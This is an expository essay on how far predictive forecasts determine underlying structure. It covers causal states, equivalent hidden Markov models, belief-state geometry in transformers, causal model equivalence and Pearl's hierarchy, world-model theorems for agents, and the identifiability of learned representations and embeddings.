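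Requiring models to be strong doesn't single out the tune either. It is as easy to sort strings by their last 500 bits as by their first 500, so "ends with this hiss" is as strong a model as "begins with this tune". The set of all strings is strong too, and simpler than both. Gács and colleagues remark that the relevant information in a painting could be the image, the brush strokes or some finer detail, depending on what interests us. We can build such an interest into the method by allowing only certain sets as models, such as sets of all strings that differ from a given string in at most a given number of places. Vereshchagin and Shen show that many of the same theorems still hold under this restriction. But someone has to choose which sets to allow, and learners who choose differently can divide the same recording into structure and noise differently, even if they use the same machine.

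## Hidden-state models of the same process

Splitting a single recording into structure and noise required choosing a machine and a list of allowed sets. A learner with forecasts for a whole process needs neither. It can group past sequences by the forecast each leads to for the entire future. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, call these groups *causal states*, although their definition uses only forecasts, not interventions. Two learners with the same forecasts will form the same groups, whatever language they use, so this is probably the strongest case in which forecasts determine a structure.

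Two pasts belong in the same group only if they give the same forecast for the entire future, not just the next observation. Suppose a source repeats a cycle of two random bits followed by a 0 if they match or a 1 if they differ. An observer who knows where the cycle begins gives 0 a probability of 0.5 at the start of a cycle, after a first bit of 0, and after a first bit of 1. But at the start of a cycle all four pairs are equally likely for the next two bits, while after a first bit of 0 they will be 00 or 11, and after a first bit of 1 they will be 01 or 10. These pasts therefore belong to three different causal states, even though they give the same forecast for the next bit.

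A learner that correctly forecasts the next symbol after *every* past also correctly forecasts the whole future, but the difference between the two forecasts still matters for what the learner has to remember at a given moment.

### Why the grouping is unique

Suppose Ada groups pasts in some other way and still forecasts as well as someone who remembers the whole past. Then none of her groups can mix pasts that lead to different forecasts. If half the pasts in a group gave heads a probability of 0.2 and the other half 0.8, she would forecast 0.5 for the group. Her uncertainty about the next flip would be 1 bit, instead of 0.72 bits if she kept the two kinds apart. So, apart from exceptions with total probability zero, each of her groups lies inside a single causal state, and knowing the group is enough to identify the state.

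Her groups may still be finer than necessary, for example if she tracks a bit that no longer affects anything. Shalizi and Crutchfield measure a predictor's memory by the average number of bits it takes to store the current group. They prove that no equally good predictor needs less memory than the causal states, and that any that needs the same finite amount must have the same states, up to relabeling. In statistical terms, the causal states are the unique minimal sufficient statistic for predicting the process.

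The theorem assumes a stationary process whose probabilities are known exactly, and it depends on forecasting futures of every length. A learner that forecast only the next five observations could merge any pasts that differ only in what they imply about the sixth, and would need less memory.

### A machine with two states and a predictor with infinitely many

A causal state summarises the past, but someone who asks for hidden structure may want the mechanism that produces the observations. Forecasts constrain this mechanism much less than they constrain causal states. The usual model is a *hidden Markov model*, which moves between states with fixed probabilities and emits a symbol at each step, so that an observer sees only the symbols.

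Travers and Crutchfield (2011), in *Equivalence of History and Generator ε-Machines*, describe a hidden-state model with two states, A and B. In A it emits a 1, then either stays or moves to B. In B it emits a 1 and stays, or emits a 0 and returns to A. Suppose the two options in each state are equally likely.

After a 0, the observer knows that the machine is in A. Now suppose n ones follow. The machine may have stayed in A throughout, which has probability $2^{-n}$, or it may have moved to B at any one of the n steps, and each of these n paths also has probability $2^{-n}$. So the probability that it is in B is n/(n + 1), and the chance that the next symbol is a 0 is

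$$\frac{n}{2(n+1)},$$

which runs 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on towards 1/2. These forecasts are all different, so every run length is a separate causal state. A perfect predictor of this two-state machine has to count the ones since the last 0, with no upper limit.

According to *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014), storing the causal state takes about 2.71 bits on average, while the two-state machine needs only 1 bit. In practice a learner can stop counting early, because the count reaches 20 or more at only about one step in 100,000, and *Nearly Maximally Predictive Features and Their Dimensions* (2017) finds that the loss from merging states shrinks exponentially with the number of states kept.

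The counter could also be the mechanism. A machine can generate the same process by keeping a count n of the ones since the last 0. At each step, it either emits a 0 with probability n/(2(n + 1)) and resets the count, or emits a 1 and increases the count by one. If Ada believes in the two-state machine and Ben believes in the counter, their forecasts will never differ. But if somebody sets Ada's machine to B, the chance of a 0 is exactly 1/2 at every step until a 0 appears. Ben's counter never gives that forecast, because its probability of a 0 is always below 1/2.

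In the counter, unlike the two-state machine, the current state and the next symbol determine the next state. Travers and Crutchfield prove that finite machines with this property are unique up to relabelling if no two of their states give the same forecasts for the whole future. The states of such a machine are the causal states. Dropping either condition removes this uniqueness, and infinitely many different hidden Markov models then generate any process that one of them can generate. The second condition rules out duplicate states. Their four-state machine for a source that alternates 1s with random bits has such duplicates, since two states are enough. The first condition helps with prediction, but the mechanism behind the data may not satisfy it.

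### Two machines of the same size

Choosing the smallest machine doesn't settle which structure is right either. Suppose the machine leaves A with probability 0.1 at each step and B with probability 0.5. Ada believes this, while Ben believes the two probabilities are swapped. The gap between zeros is the time spent in A plus the time spent in B, and swapping the probabilities doesn't change the distribution of that sum. So the two machines give every sequence the same probability. This also follows from Travers and Crutchfield's general formula, which stays the same when the two probabilities are swapped.

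Both learners expect a 0 every 12 steps on average. Ada thinks the machine spends 10 of those steps in A, and Ben thinks it spends 2. After a 0 and then two 1s, both give a 7.4 per cent chance that the next output is 0, but Ada gives a 15 per cent chance that the machine is in B, and Ben gives 74 per cent. An engineer who wanted 0s more often could try to make the machine leave A sooner. This would shorten the average gap by up to nine steps if Ada is right, but by at most one if Ben is right.

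In the late 1950s David Blackwell and L. Koopmans asked when two hidden mechanisms of this kind produce the same observations. They posed the question for functions of a Markov chain, where the observer sees only a label that several states may share. *Reductions of Hidden Information Sources* reports that the problem remained unsolved for almost 40 years. Ito, Amari and Kobayashi published a paper on it in 1992.

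For any two particular finite machines, linear algebra provides a test. If $\eta_s$ is the observer's probability that the machine is now in state $s$, and $P_s(w)$ is the probability that a machine in state $s$ goes on to emit the string $w$, then

$$P(w \mid \text{past}) = \sum_s \eta_s\, P_s(w).$$

Each string therefore corresponds to a list of numbers, one $P_s(w)$ for every state of either machine. If the machines have m and n states, these lists span at most m + n dimensions. Allowing strings one symbol longer either adds at least one dimension or adds none, and once it adds none, allowing even longer strings adds none either. So if the machines give the same probabilities to all strings of length m + n − 1, they give the same probabilities to strings of every length. For Ada's and Ben's machines, it's enough to check the eight strings of three symbols.

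The same formula shows how equivalent models differ. Every forecast is a weighted sum of the observer's beliefs about the hidden state, so two learners who make the same forecasts must have related beliefs. Ben's probability that the machine is in B, for example, is always five times Ada's. More generally, Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025) note in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* that the beliefs of minimal models of a process are unique up to a linear transformation. The networks that Nielsen and colleagues study are also equivalent up to a linear transformation.

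### Looking for beliefs inside transformers

A neural network that predicts such a process well might contain any of these descriptions, or none. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol produced by sources whose hidden states the researchers knew.

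The Mess3 source has three states and three symbols. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9 or moves to one of the other two, then emits the symbol for the state it is now in with probability 0.85. An observer's belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to one, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences form a fractal. *Discovering Causal Structure with Reproducing-Kernel Hilbert Space ε-Machines* (2020) notes that Mess3 has uncountably many causal states.

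The transformer had four layers, represented each position in a sequence by 64 numbers, and saw at most ten symbols at a time. After training, Shai and colleagues recorded these numbers for every possible input and used linear regression to predict the correct beliefs from them. The predictions formed the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. A regression fitted to 20 per cent of the inputs also worked on the other 80 per cent. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce fractals from just any data.

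However, Mess3 is a weak test of whether the network represents anything beyond its next-symbol forecast. In each state, the source emits that state's own symbol next with probability 0.77 and each of the others with probability 0.11. Subtracting 0.114 from the forecast probability of each symbol and dividing by 0.659 therefore gives the belief in the corresponding state. A network that forecasts the next symbol correctly has in effect output its belief.

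The three-step cycle is a better test because an observer who doesn't know where the cycle begins can end up in 36 different belief states, many of which have the same next-symbol forecast. Shai and colleagues measured the distance between the network's representations of each pair of beliefs. The distances between the correct beliefs accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in these measurements, while differences between next-symbol forecasts accounted for only 31 per cent. They found the full pattern only when they combined the activations of all the layers. They had expected the final layer to lose some of it, since it only has to produce the next forecast.

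So the transformer kept information about the distant future even though the researchers had trained it only to predict the next symbol. This information becomes useful later, when two pasts that had the same next-symbol forecast start to require different ones. A recurrent network, which carries forward only its current state, can't predict optimally without it. It is less clear that a transformer needs it, because a transformer can look back at all the earlier symbols in its window. Rick Goldstein set the weights of a transformer by hand so that it predicts the cycle perfectly, and its activations don't represent the beliefs linearly. Perfect forecasts therefore don't require a linear representation, so trained transformers must have one partly because of how training works.

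### "Quantum" and "post-quantum" states

The formula for the probability of a string still works if some of the $\eta_s$ are negative, as long as every forecast is between 0 and 1. If beliefs don't have to be probabilities, a few numbers can be enough to predict some processes that no finite hidden Markov model generates. Riechers and colleagues trained networks on two such processes as well as on Mess3.

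In the first, which they call the Bloch Walk, an observer's belief is a point in a disc. With the settings they used, the chance of symbol 0 varies with the point's height, from about 18 to 32 per cent, and the chance of symbol 1 moves the opposite way. The point's horizontal position does the same for symbols 2 and 3. The two coordinates also describe the state of a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, and each symbol changes them as a quantum measurement would. The second, the Moon process, needs three dimensions, and no finite quantum system can generate it, which is why it is called "post-quantum".

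They trained transformers and three kinds of recurrent network, again only to predict the next symbol, and fitted a linear map from the activations to the beliefs. To see whether the map preserved the relations between pasts, they compared the angles between pairs of beliefs with the angles between the corresponding points recovered from transformers and from LSTMs, one of the recurrent kinds. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the scores were between 0.99 and 1.00 for all three processes. A classical model that remembers only the last three symbols scored 0.5 to 0.88 for Mess3, 0.42 to 0.56 for the Bloch Walk and 0.36 for the Moon process. Networks with random weights gave poor fits.

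These networks do ordinary arithmetic on real numbers, with no physical quantum process involved. Real numbers can represent a point in a disc as easily as a point in a triangle. The paper claims that networks "discover" quantum models and prefer them to classical ones, but its comparison supports a narrower claim because the three-symbol model only approximates the Bloch Walk. That model also treats many pasts as either identical or completely unrelated, whereas the networks placed pasts with similar futures close together.

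An exact classical model of the Bloch Walk needs infinitely many states, but the two numbers in the disc are weighted sums of its beliefs. The regression would therefore also succeed on a network that represented this classical model linearly. Ada's and Ben's two-state machines pose the same problem. Multiplying the output of a regression that recovers Ada's beliefs by five gives Ben's, so the regression can't show whether a network represents a machine slow to leave A or one slow to leave B. Riechers and colleagues say that the geometry depends only on the process, not on the model that generated it. The probes thus recover what all exact models of a process share, which is its forecasts for the whole future in compact linear form.

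Shai and colleagues did not test whether their transformer uses this representation to update its beliefs or only contains it. Their sources had three to five states and two or three symbols. Riechers and colleagues expect the most advanced AI models to use similar compression, but they tested only small networks on artificial sources. For natural language, the beliefs would have more dimensions than a network has activations at each position, so a language model could represent them only in compressed form. Shai and colleagues leave open what the compression would discard.

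## Causal models that fit the same observations

Ada's and Ben's two-state machines differed in something neither learner could see. Learners can also disagree about how two fully visible things are related. Suppose somebody notes once a day whether each of two lamps, X and Y, is on. Each lamp is on half the time, independently of other days, and the two match on 80 per cent of days, so the four combinations have these probabilities:

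| | Y on | Y off |
|---|---|---|
| X on | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| X off | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Ada thinks X controls Y. In her model, X goes on and off at random, and a sensor makes Y match X with probability 0.8. Ben thinks Y controls X in the same way. Cleo, a third learner, thinks a hidden timer controls both, with X always following the timer and Y following it with probability 0.8. When X is on, all three expect Y to be on with probability 0.8. Their models are *observationally equivalent*, meaning they give the same probabilities to everything one can passively observe, so further passive observation doesn't change the odds between them.

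The three learners disagree as soon as someone switches a lamp by hand:

| Model | Chance that Y is on after we switch X on | Chance that X is on after we switch Y on |
|---|---|---|
| X causes Y (Ada) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Y causes X (Ben) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A hidden timer causes both (Cleo) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

### Seeing and doing

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) uses *structural causal models* to state such disagreements. These models have background variables, whose probabilities come from outside the model, and observed variables, each computed by a function from background variables and other observed ones. In Ada's model, X copies a fair coin, and Y copies X, except that a second, loaded coin reverses Y's value one time in five. An intervention replaces a variable's function with a constant and leaves every other function alone.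 If we set X to "on" in Ada's model, Y's function still uses X, so Y is on with probability 0.8. In Ben's model, Y's function doesn't use X, so the probability that Y is on stays at 0.5.

Confusing the two kinds of probability can reverse a conclusion. In one of their invented examples, doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure, all of whom have a natural resistance to the disease. Of the patients who take the drug, 74 per cent survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who don't. But the drug kills patients without the resistance. If everyone took it, 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if nobody did.

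Passive data do limit the possible effects of an intervention. On 40 per cent of days both lamps are on, and on 10 per cent only X is on. Switching X on changes nothing on those days, because X was already on. On the other half of days, we don't know whether Y would be on if we switched X on. So any learner who accepts the table must put the chance that Y is on after we switch X on between 0.4 and 0.9.

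### Graphs that imply the same independences

We can draw a causal model as a graph, with an arrow from each variable to every variable whose function uses it. Suppose we add a third lamp, Z, and the arrows run X → Z → Y. X is on half the time, Z differs from X with probability 0.1, and Y differs from Z with probability 0.1. X and Y then match 82 per cent of the time, but someone who knows Z learns nothing more about Y from X. The reversed chain, Y → Z → X, gives the same probabilities. But if we switch X on, Y is on with probability 0.82 in the first chain and 0.5 in the reversed one.

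The arrows X → Z ← Y produce a different pattern of dependence. Suppose X and Y are independent, and Z is on exactly when at least one of them is on. X alone carries no information about Y, but if Z is on and X is off, Y must be on.

Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl turned this contrast into a general test around 1990, in a paper now online as *On the Equivalence of Causal Models* (2013). Two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same *colliders*, which are places where arrows from two unlinked variables meet. The two chains have the same links and no collider, so no test of independence can distinguish them. The same is true of X → Y and Y → X.

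A learner can therefore identify from the data the links, the colliders, and any other arrows whose directions follow from these. For example, if a fourth lamp, W, is linked only to Z in the graph X → Z ← Y, the arrow must run from Z to W, because an arrow from W to Z would create new colliders.

Even this much requires assumptions. The graph has to include every common cause of its variables, which rules out Cleo's timer. Learners usually also assume *faithfulness*, meaning that no independence arises merely because influences cancel. Suppose X raises Z by one unit, Z raises Y by one unit, and X also lowers Y directly by one unit. X and Y are then independent, but become dependent once we know Z. A collider produces the same pattern, so a learner who assumes faithfulness will conclude that Y causes Z when Z causes Y. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic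 Markov condition*, note that such cancellations need exactly tuned values, which have probability zero if the values are drawn independently from a smooth distribution. But engineers sometimes tune them on purpose, as in a good thermostat, which makes the indoor temperature nearly independent of the outdoor temperature.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues follow Pearl in sorting questions into three layers: seeing, doing, and imagining what would have happened otherwise. For a given true model, a layer *collapses* to a lower one if every model that agrees with the true one about the lower layer also agrees with it about the higher one. If doing collapsed to seeing, anyone with correct forecasts would also be right about every intervention. They prove, in their causal hierarchy theorem, that the layers almost never collapse.

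"Almost never" has an exact meaning here. Suppose there are finitely many observed variables, each with finitely many values, and models count as the same if they agree on all three layers. A finite list of probabilities then describes each model, so the models fill a region of a finite-dimensional space. The models for which any collapse occurs have zero volume in that region, just as a line has zero area in a square. A model drawn at random from a smooth distribution over the region therefore has probability zero of being one of them.

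The exceptions concern only the step from doing to imagining, because seeing never settles every question about doing. If some observed variable in the true model influences another, a rival model can reproduce all the observations with a single hidden common cause, as Cleo's does. If none does, a rival can add an influence that passive data never reveal. For example, suppose two hidden fair coins determine two lamps, X and Y. X is on when the coins match, and Y is on when the first coin is heads, so the lamps are independent. A rival model could add a rule that Y also comes on if X is on while the first coin shows tails and the second heads. Passive data never show this rule in effect, because X is off whenever the coins differ. But if we switch X on by hand, Y is on three-quarters of the time under the rival model and half the time under the original.

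The theorem allows every model that fits the data, but background knowledge can rule some of them out. Someone who knows that lamp X changes before lamp Y, and that nothing influences both, can conclude that switching X on gives Y a 0.8 chance of being on. Volume may also be the wrong measure of how common the exceptions are. Models in which Y copies X perfectly have zero volume, but people often build devices that behave this way, and for these, experiments do settle what would have happened otherwise. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) avoid choosing a measure of volume. They prove that substantive causal inference without assumptions is possible only in a *meager* set of models, meaning one that is small in a topological sense.

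### After every experiment

Switching each lamp by hand and watching the other would show whether Ada, Ben or Cleo is right. Suppose the experiments support Ada, and Ben accepts that X causes Y. They can still disagree about how X affects Y. Ada thinks Y copies X on 80 per cent of days and does the opposite on the rest. Ben thinks Y copies X on 60 per cent of days, stays on whatever X does on 20 per cent, and stays off whatever X does on the other 20 per cent. Both predict that Y will be on with probability 0.8 after we switch X on, and 0.2 after we switch X off.

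Ada and Ben also disagree about what would have happened on a day when both lamps were on if X had been off. Ada is certain that Y would have been off too. Ben gives that 75 per cent, because in his model Y would be on whenever X is on for 80 days in every hundred, and Y copies X on only 60 of those 80. No experiment can decide between them, since nobody can run the same day twice. The experimental results are consistent with any answer from 75 to 100 per cent.

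Models that fit the same observations can also disagree completely. Bareinboim and colleagues imagine a randomised trial in which half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients survive. These results fit a model in which the treatment affects no one, but also one in which it saves half of the patients and kills the other half. For a patient who took the treatment and died, the probability that they would have survived without it is 0 in the first model and 1 in the second. Deciding whether the doctor is to blame requires this probability, which can't be calculated from the trial data.

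### Does simplicity pick a direction?

One might hope to choose between causal models that fit equally well by taking the simpler one. Janzing and Schölkopf illustrate the idea with a binary variable X and a measurement Y. X takes either value with equal probability, and Y follows a bell curve whose centre depends on X. If the centres are far enough apart, Y's overall distribution has two humps. These are easy to explain if X causes Y, since each value of X produces one hump, but they have no explanation if Y causes X.

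Counting the numbers needed to specify each model makes the intuition more precise. The model in which X causes Y has three: the midpoint between the two centres, the distance between them, and the width of the curves. The model in which Y causes X has five: the same three to describe the distribution of Y, plus the midpoint and steepness of the S-shaped curve that describes how the chance of each value of X depends on Y. But the last two follow exactly from the first three, which would be a strange coincidence if Y really were the cause.

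The principle at work is that a cause's distribution and the mechanism that produces its effect should contain no information about each other. *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* (2017) mentions solar cells: more efficient cells change how much power sunlight yields, but not the sunlight. If the principle holds, describing the cause and then the mechanism gives the shortest total description of the joint distribution, up to a constant. One can then infer the direction by comparing

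$$K(P_X) + K(P_{Y|X}) \quad \text{with} \quad K(P_Y) + K(P_{X|Y}),$$

where K is again the length of the shortest program.

Janzing and Schölkopf derive this from a broader idea, the *algorithmic Markov condition*. It applies to individual strings, such as two similar texts, and requires that

$$K(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = \sum_j K(x_j \mid pa_j^*)$$

up to a constant, where $pa_j^*$ is the shortest description of the direct causes of $x_j$. The condition alone doesn't give a direction. For two strings, describing x first and then y takes as many bits as the reverse, up to a constant. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) concludes that the condition identifies only a class of equivalent graphs, and that the independence of cause and mechanism is a further postulate.

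Comparing the lengths of the two lamp models can settle little. In Ada's model, a fair coin sets one lamp and the other matches it with probability 0.8. Ben's model is the same with the lamps swapped, so any difference in length comes from how a particular machine names the lamps. Unequal probabilities don't generally help either. A joint distribution of two binary variables takes three numbers whichever variable comes first, so neither direction is shorter unless its numbers happen to be rounder.

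The bell curves do better, since the right direction needs two fewer numbers. If each number takes 20 bits, that direction's description is 40 bits shorter, and a learner who weights models by $2^{-\text{length}}$ will favour X as the cause by about a trillion to one. But Ben's machine may give different lengths. With 1,000-bit translators, as in the earlier example, one program must be more than 2,000 bits shorter than another to be sure of staying shorter on a different machine. Each direction's total is the sum of two descriptions, so here the difference must exceed 4,000 bits. For the two extra numbers to make up that difference, each would need about 600 decimal digits.

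Collecting more data hardly helps. In forecasting, the constant is spread over more observations as data accumulate. Here the learner is describing a fixed law, and its description grows only as the data determine more digits, with each further digit taking about a hundred times as many observations. So the constant outweighs the evidence for any simple mechanism, but not necessarily for a very intricate one, such as a response curve with thousands of independent bumps, which the reverse description might have to state twice.

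In practice, people restrict the models to make causal inference possible. *Causal Inference by Stochastic Complexity* assumes no hidden common cause. Since nobody can compute K, it suggests replacing the shortest program with the shortest description in a class of models chosen beforehand. The result then depends on the choice of class, as it did before on the choice of machine.

Some restrictions on causal models leave only one direction of causation that fits the observations. Suppose X is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10, and Y is X plus a random error between −1 and 1. Given X, the spread of Y is always the same. Given Y, the spread of X varies: if Y is 5, X can be anywhere from 4 to 6, but if Y is 10.9, X must be between 9.9 and 10. If we assume that the effect is the cause plus an error of constant spread, X must be the cause. This test fails if the distributions are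 bell curves, because the spread is then constant in both directions. A learner who lets the error vary with the cause can always fit the reverse direction perfectly. We therefore identify the cause through the assumption about errors rather than through simplicity, and we would need experiments on similar systems to justify that assumption.

### What a competent agent must know

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a decision after somebody intervenes on its environment and tells it what changed. They prove that if the agent decides well after a wide enough range of interventions, one can work out the environment's causal model from the agent's decisions alone.

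Suppose an agent bets on whether lamp Y is on. We switch X on with probability q and otherwise switch Y off, and the agent knows q. If X causes Y, then Y is on with probability 0.8q, so the agent should bet on "on" once q exceeds 0.625. If Ben or Cleo is right, the probability is only 0.5q, and "on" is never the better bet. Someone who watches only the bets can recover the effect of X on Y by dividing 0.5 by the value of q at which the agent starts betting on "on".

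The general proof uses the same trick for every variable that influences the agent's payoff. It needs several assumptions:

- The agent decides optimally after every *local* intervention, which changes a variable by a rule that doesn't look at the others, and after every random mixture of such interventions.
- The environment's variables include all their common causes, though the agent needn't observe them all.
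- The agent's decision affects its payoff directly, without changing the environment, and the best decision depends on the environment's probabilities.
- The environment isn't finely tuned. For example, if X affects only the spread of Y, and the payoff depends only on Y's average, the agent's decisions can't reveal X's influence. Such cases have zero volume among all possible parameter values.

If the agent is only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate and may omit weak causal links. When the agent's payoff falls slightly short of optimal, the model's error grows in proportion to the shortfall. Richens and Everitt also expect the result to hold when decisions do change the environment. A follow-up, *Agents robust to distribution shifts learn causal world models even under mediation*, cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026), addresses that case.

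The conclusion is arguably close to the assumption, since an agent that does well after every intervention must already know a great deal about interventions. That is why the result is compatible with the causal hierarchy theorem. An agent that has seen only the passive record of the lamps can't be sure of choosing well after every intervention, unless it makes assumptions that happen to be right. Still, the result isn't trivial, because the way a single decision changes across interventions determines the relations among all the variables that affect the payoff, including those the agent never observes.

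Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the environment fixed and vary the goals instead. The environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees the current state and can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states, given each action, never change. The agent's choices are deterministic. A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several such sequences. The agent's probability of achieving each goal must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

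To estimate the chance p that an action in state s leads to state s′, their algorithm offers the agent two goals. One is to try the action a hundred times and reach s′ at most k times, and the other is to try it a hundred times and reach s′ more than k times. The agent's first action shows which goal it is pursuing. If p is 0.3, a good agent chooses "more than k" for small k and changes to "at most k" when k is about 30. Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate of p can be off by at most

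$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For p = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and goals of 101 steps, the bound is about 0.07, so the values of p implied by any two agents that meet this standard differ by at most 0.14, however differently the agents work inside.

The theorem does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues construct such an agent that behaves optimally whatever the transition probabilities are, so those probabilities cannot be inferred from its choices. They also tested the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption.

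The paper acknowledges that its theorem shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge lookup table listing a good action for every goal and history would also encode one. The agent can fail to learn rare transitions, because when a transition's probability p is small, the allowed error may be many times larger than p.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the assumptions by extending the theorem to agents that choose at random and to environments that they only partly observe. For random agents, δ must be below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between the two goals, and then pursues the chosen one as well as possible, always succeeds half the time. That satisfies the standard when δ is one half or more, but the coin toss carries no information about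 p. Cifuentes also shows that competence at a much smaller set of goals is enough.

Even an agent that is competent at many goals may not know the direction of every causal arrow. Suppose the state of the environment is whether each of the two lamps, X and Y, is on or off, and the agent's actions affect the probabilities of the four combinations. The agent needs only those probabilities to plan for any goal. Richens and colleagues point out that almost any such set of probabilities is compatible with X causing Y and with Y causing X within the same time step. The agent could therefore achieve every goal as well as possible without knowing which lamp controls the other, as long as no one changed how either lamp worked.

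## Internal representations of models with matching outputs

Ada, Ben and Cleo disagreed about what controlled the lamps, but they were all describing the same two lamps. In a neural network, training determines what the internal variables represent, so two networks with the same outputs might represent quite different quantities. Whether they do depends largely on how constrained each network's mapping from internal variables to outputs is.

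### Rotating the hidden variables

Suppose a learner sees pictures of discs that vary in brightness and size. Ada's model has two independent latent variables, $z_1$ for brightness and $z_2$ for size. Each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A *decoder*, a function from latent variables to observations, turns them into a picture. Ben's model instead has

$$u_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad u_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2},$$

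which are Ada's variables rotated by 45 degrees. The probability density of Ada's pair depends only on its distance from the origin, and a rotation doesn't change distances, so Ben's variables are also independent bell curves with standard deviation 1. His decoder first rotates them back and then draws exactly as hers does. Both models give every picture the same probability. Yet raising Ada's first variable by one unit makes the disc brighter, while raising Ben's first variable by one unit makes it brighter and larger, by 0.71 units each.

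Ben can also rotate different points by different amounts, for example by rotating each point by an angle equal to its distance from the origin. Every point stays on its own circle, where the density is constant, so the new variables are again independent and follow bell curves. But a linear map can no longer turn Ada's variables into Ben's.

For linear blends, assuming that the sources are not normally distributed rules out rotations. The assumption doesn't help here because a flexible decoder can also undo any change in the shape of a distribution. We can stretch independent variables with any smooth distributions into normal ones, rotate the result, and stretch the new variables back into the original shapes.

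Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that nonlinear independent component analysis, the search for independent sources behind an arbitrary nonlinear blend, has no unique solution. A solution is easy to construct from any data. For people's heights and weights, for example, the first source can be a person's height percentile and the second their weight percentile among people of the same height. These two sources are independent, and together they determine height and weight exactly. If we start with weight instead, we get a different pair of sources that works just as well, so we can't tell from independence alone which sources are real.

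In 2019 Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved a similar theorem about *disentangled* representations, in which each latent variable corresponds to one meaningful factor, such as brightness. For any model with at least two independent latent variables, infinitely many others produce the same distribution of observations even though each of their latent variables depends on all of the original ones. So without further assumptions, no method can learn from unlabelled observations which version is disentangled.

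Extra information can remove much of this freedom. Suppose the pictures come in two batches, and the learner knows which batch each picture belongs to. Brightness has standard deviation 1 in both batches, while size has standard deviation 1 in the first and 3 in the second. Ben's 45-degree rotation still gives independent variables in the first batch, but in the second his two variables have a correlation of 0.8. Requiring the latent variables to be independent *within each batch* therefore rules out his model.

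*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) describes a 2018 theorem of this kind by Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner. Each observation is paired with an extra variable, such as a batch number, and a classifier learns to tell genuine pairs from mismatched ones. If the blend is invertible and the extra variable affects the sources in enough different ways, the classifier recovers the true sources up to a linear map and a shift. But independence within each batch is still an assumption. Ben could keep his rotated variables, accept that they are correlated in the second batch, and forecast every picture as well as before.

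### When equal outputs fix the embeddings

The rotated models had the same outputs because a decoder can undo almost anything. Many neural networks, as mentioned earlier, get their probabilities from inner products, which is a much less flexible last step. If the input $x$ has the vector $f(x)$, called its embedding, and each possible output $y$ has the vector $g(y)$, the probability of an output is

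$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}.$$

In a language model, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is the next token, which is a word or part of one. The function $f$ is the network up to its last layer, and $g$ is usually a lookup table.

Roeder and colleagues give a short proof that equal outputs then imply linearly related embeddings. If we divide the probability of output $a$ by that of output $b$, the sums cancel, which leaves

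$$\log \frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = f(x)\cdot\big(g(a) - g(b)\big).$$

Suppose Ada's and Ben's networks give every output the same probability, and both have embeddings with $M$ components. Choose one output as a reference and $M$ others to compare with it. Let the columns of the matrix $L$ be the $M$ differences between Ada's output vectors and her reference vector, and define $L'$ in the same way for Ben. Since the log odds are the same,

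$$L^{\top} f(x) = L'^{\top} f'(x)$$

for every input. If $L$ is invertible, it follows that $f(x) = A f'(x)$, where $A = (L^{\top})^{-1} L'^{\top}$ is the same matrix for all inputs. If Ada's embeddings also extend in all $M$ dimensions, $A$ cannot flatten any of them, so it is invertible too.

These two requirements on Ada's network make up the *diversity condition*. The differences between its output vectors must span the whole $M$-dimensional space, and so must its embeddings. This requires at least $M + 1$ possible outputs. Image classifiers with a few categories often have too few, but language models easily have enough. GPT-2, for example, chooses among about 50,000 tokens and has embeddings with around a thousand components.

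An example with three outputs and two-dimensional embeddings shows why the theorem holds. If Ada's two difference vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each of her embeddings lists the log odds of the second and third outputs against the first. If Ben's are (2, 0) and (1, 1), an input with log odds of 4 and 3 has the embedding (4, 3) in Ada's network and (2, 1) in his. Under the diversity condition, then, an embedding is a list of log odds in other coordinates. The theorem does not extend to earlier layers, where two networks may compute the same log odds in different ways.

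The theorem also doesn't fix the angles between embeddings. Suppose two of Ada's embeddings are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular. If we multiply the first component of every embedding by 10 and divide the first component of every output vector by 10, the outputs stay the same. The two embeddings become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and the cosine of the angle between them rises from 0 to 0.98. People often use this cosine to measure how similarly a network represents two inputs, but the forecasts alone don't determine it.

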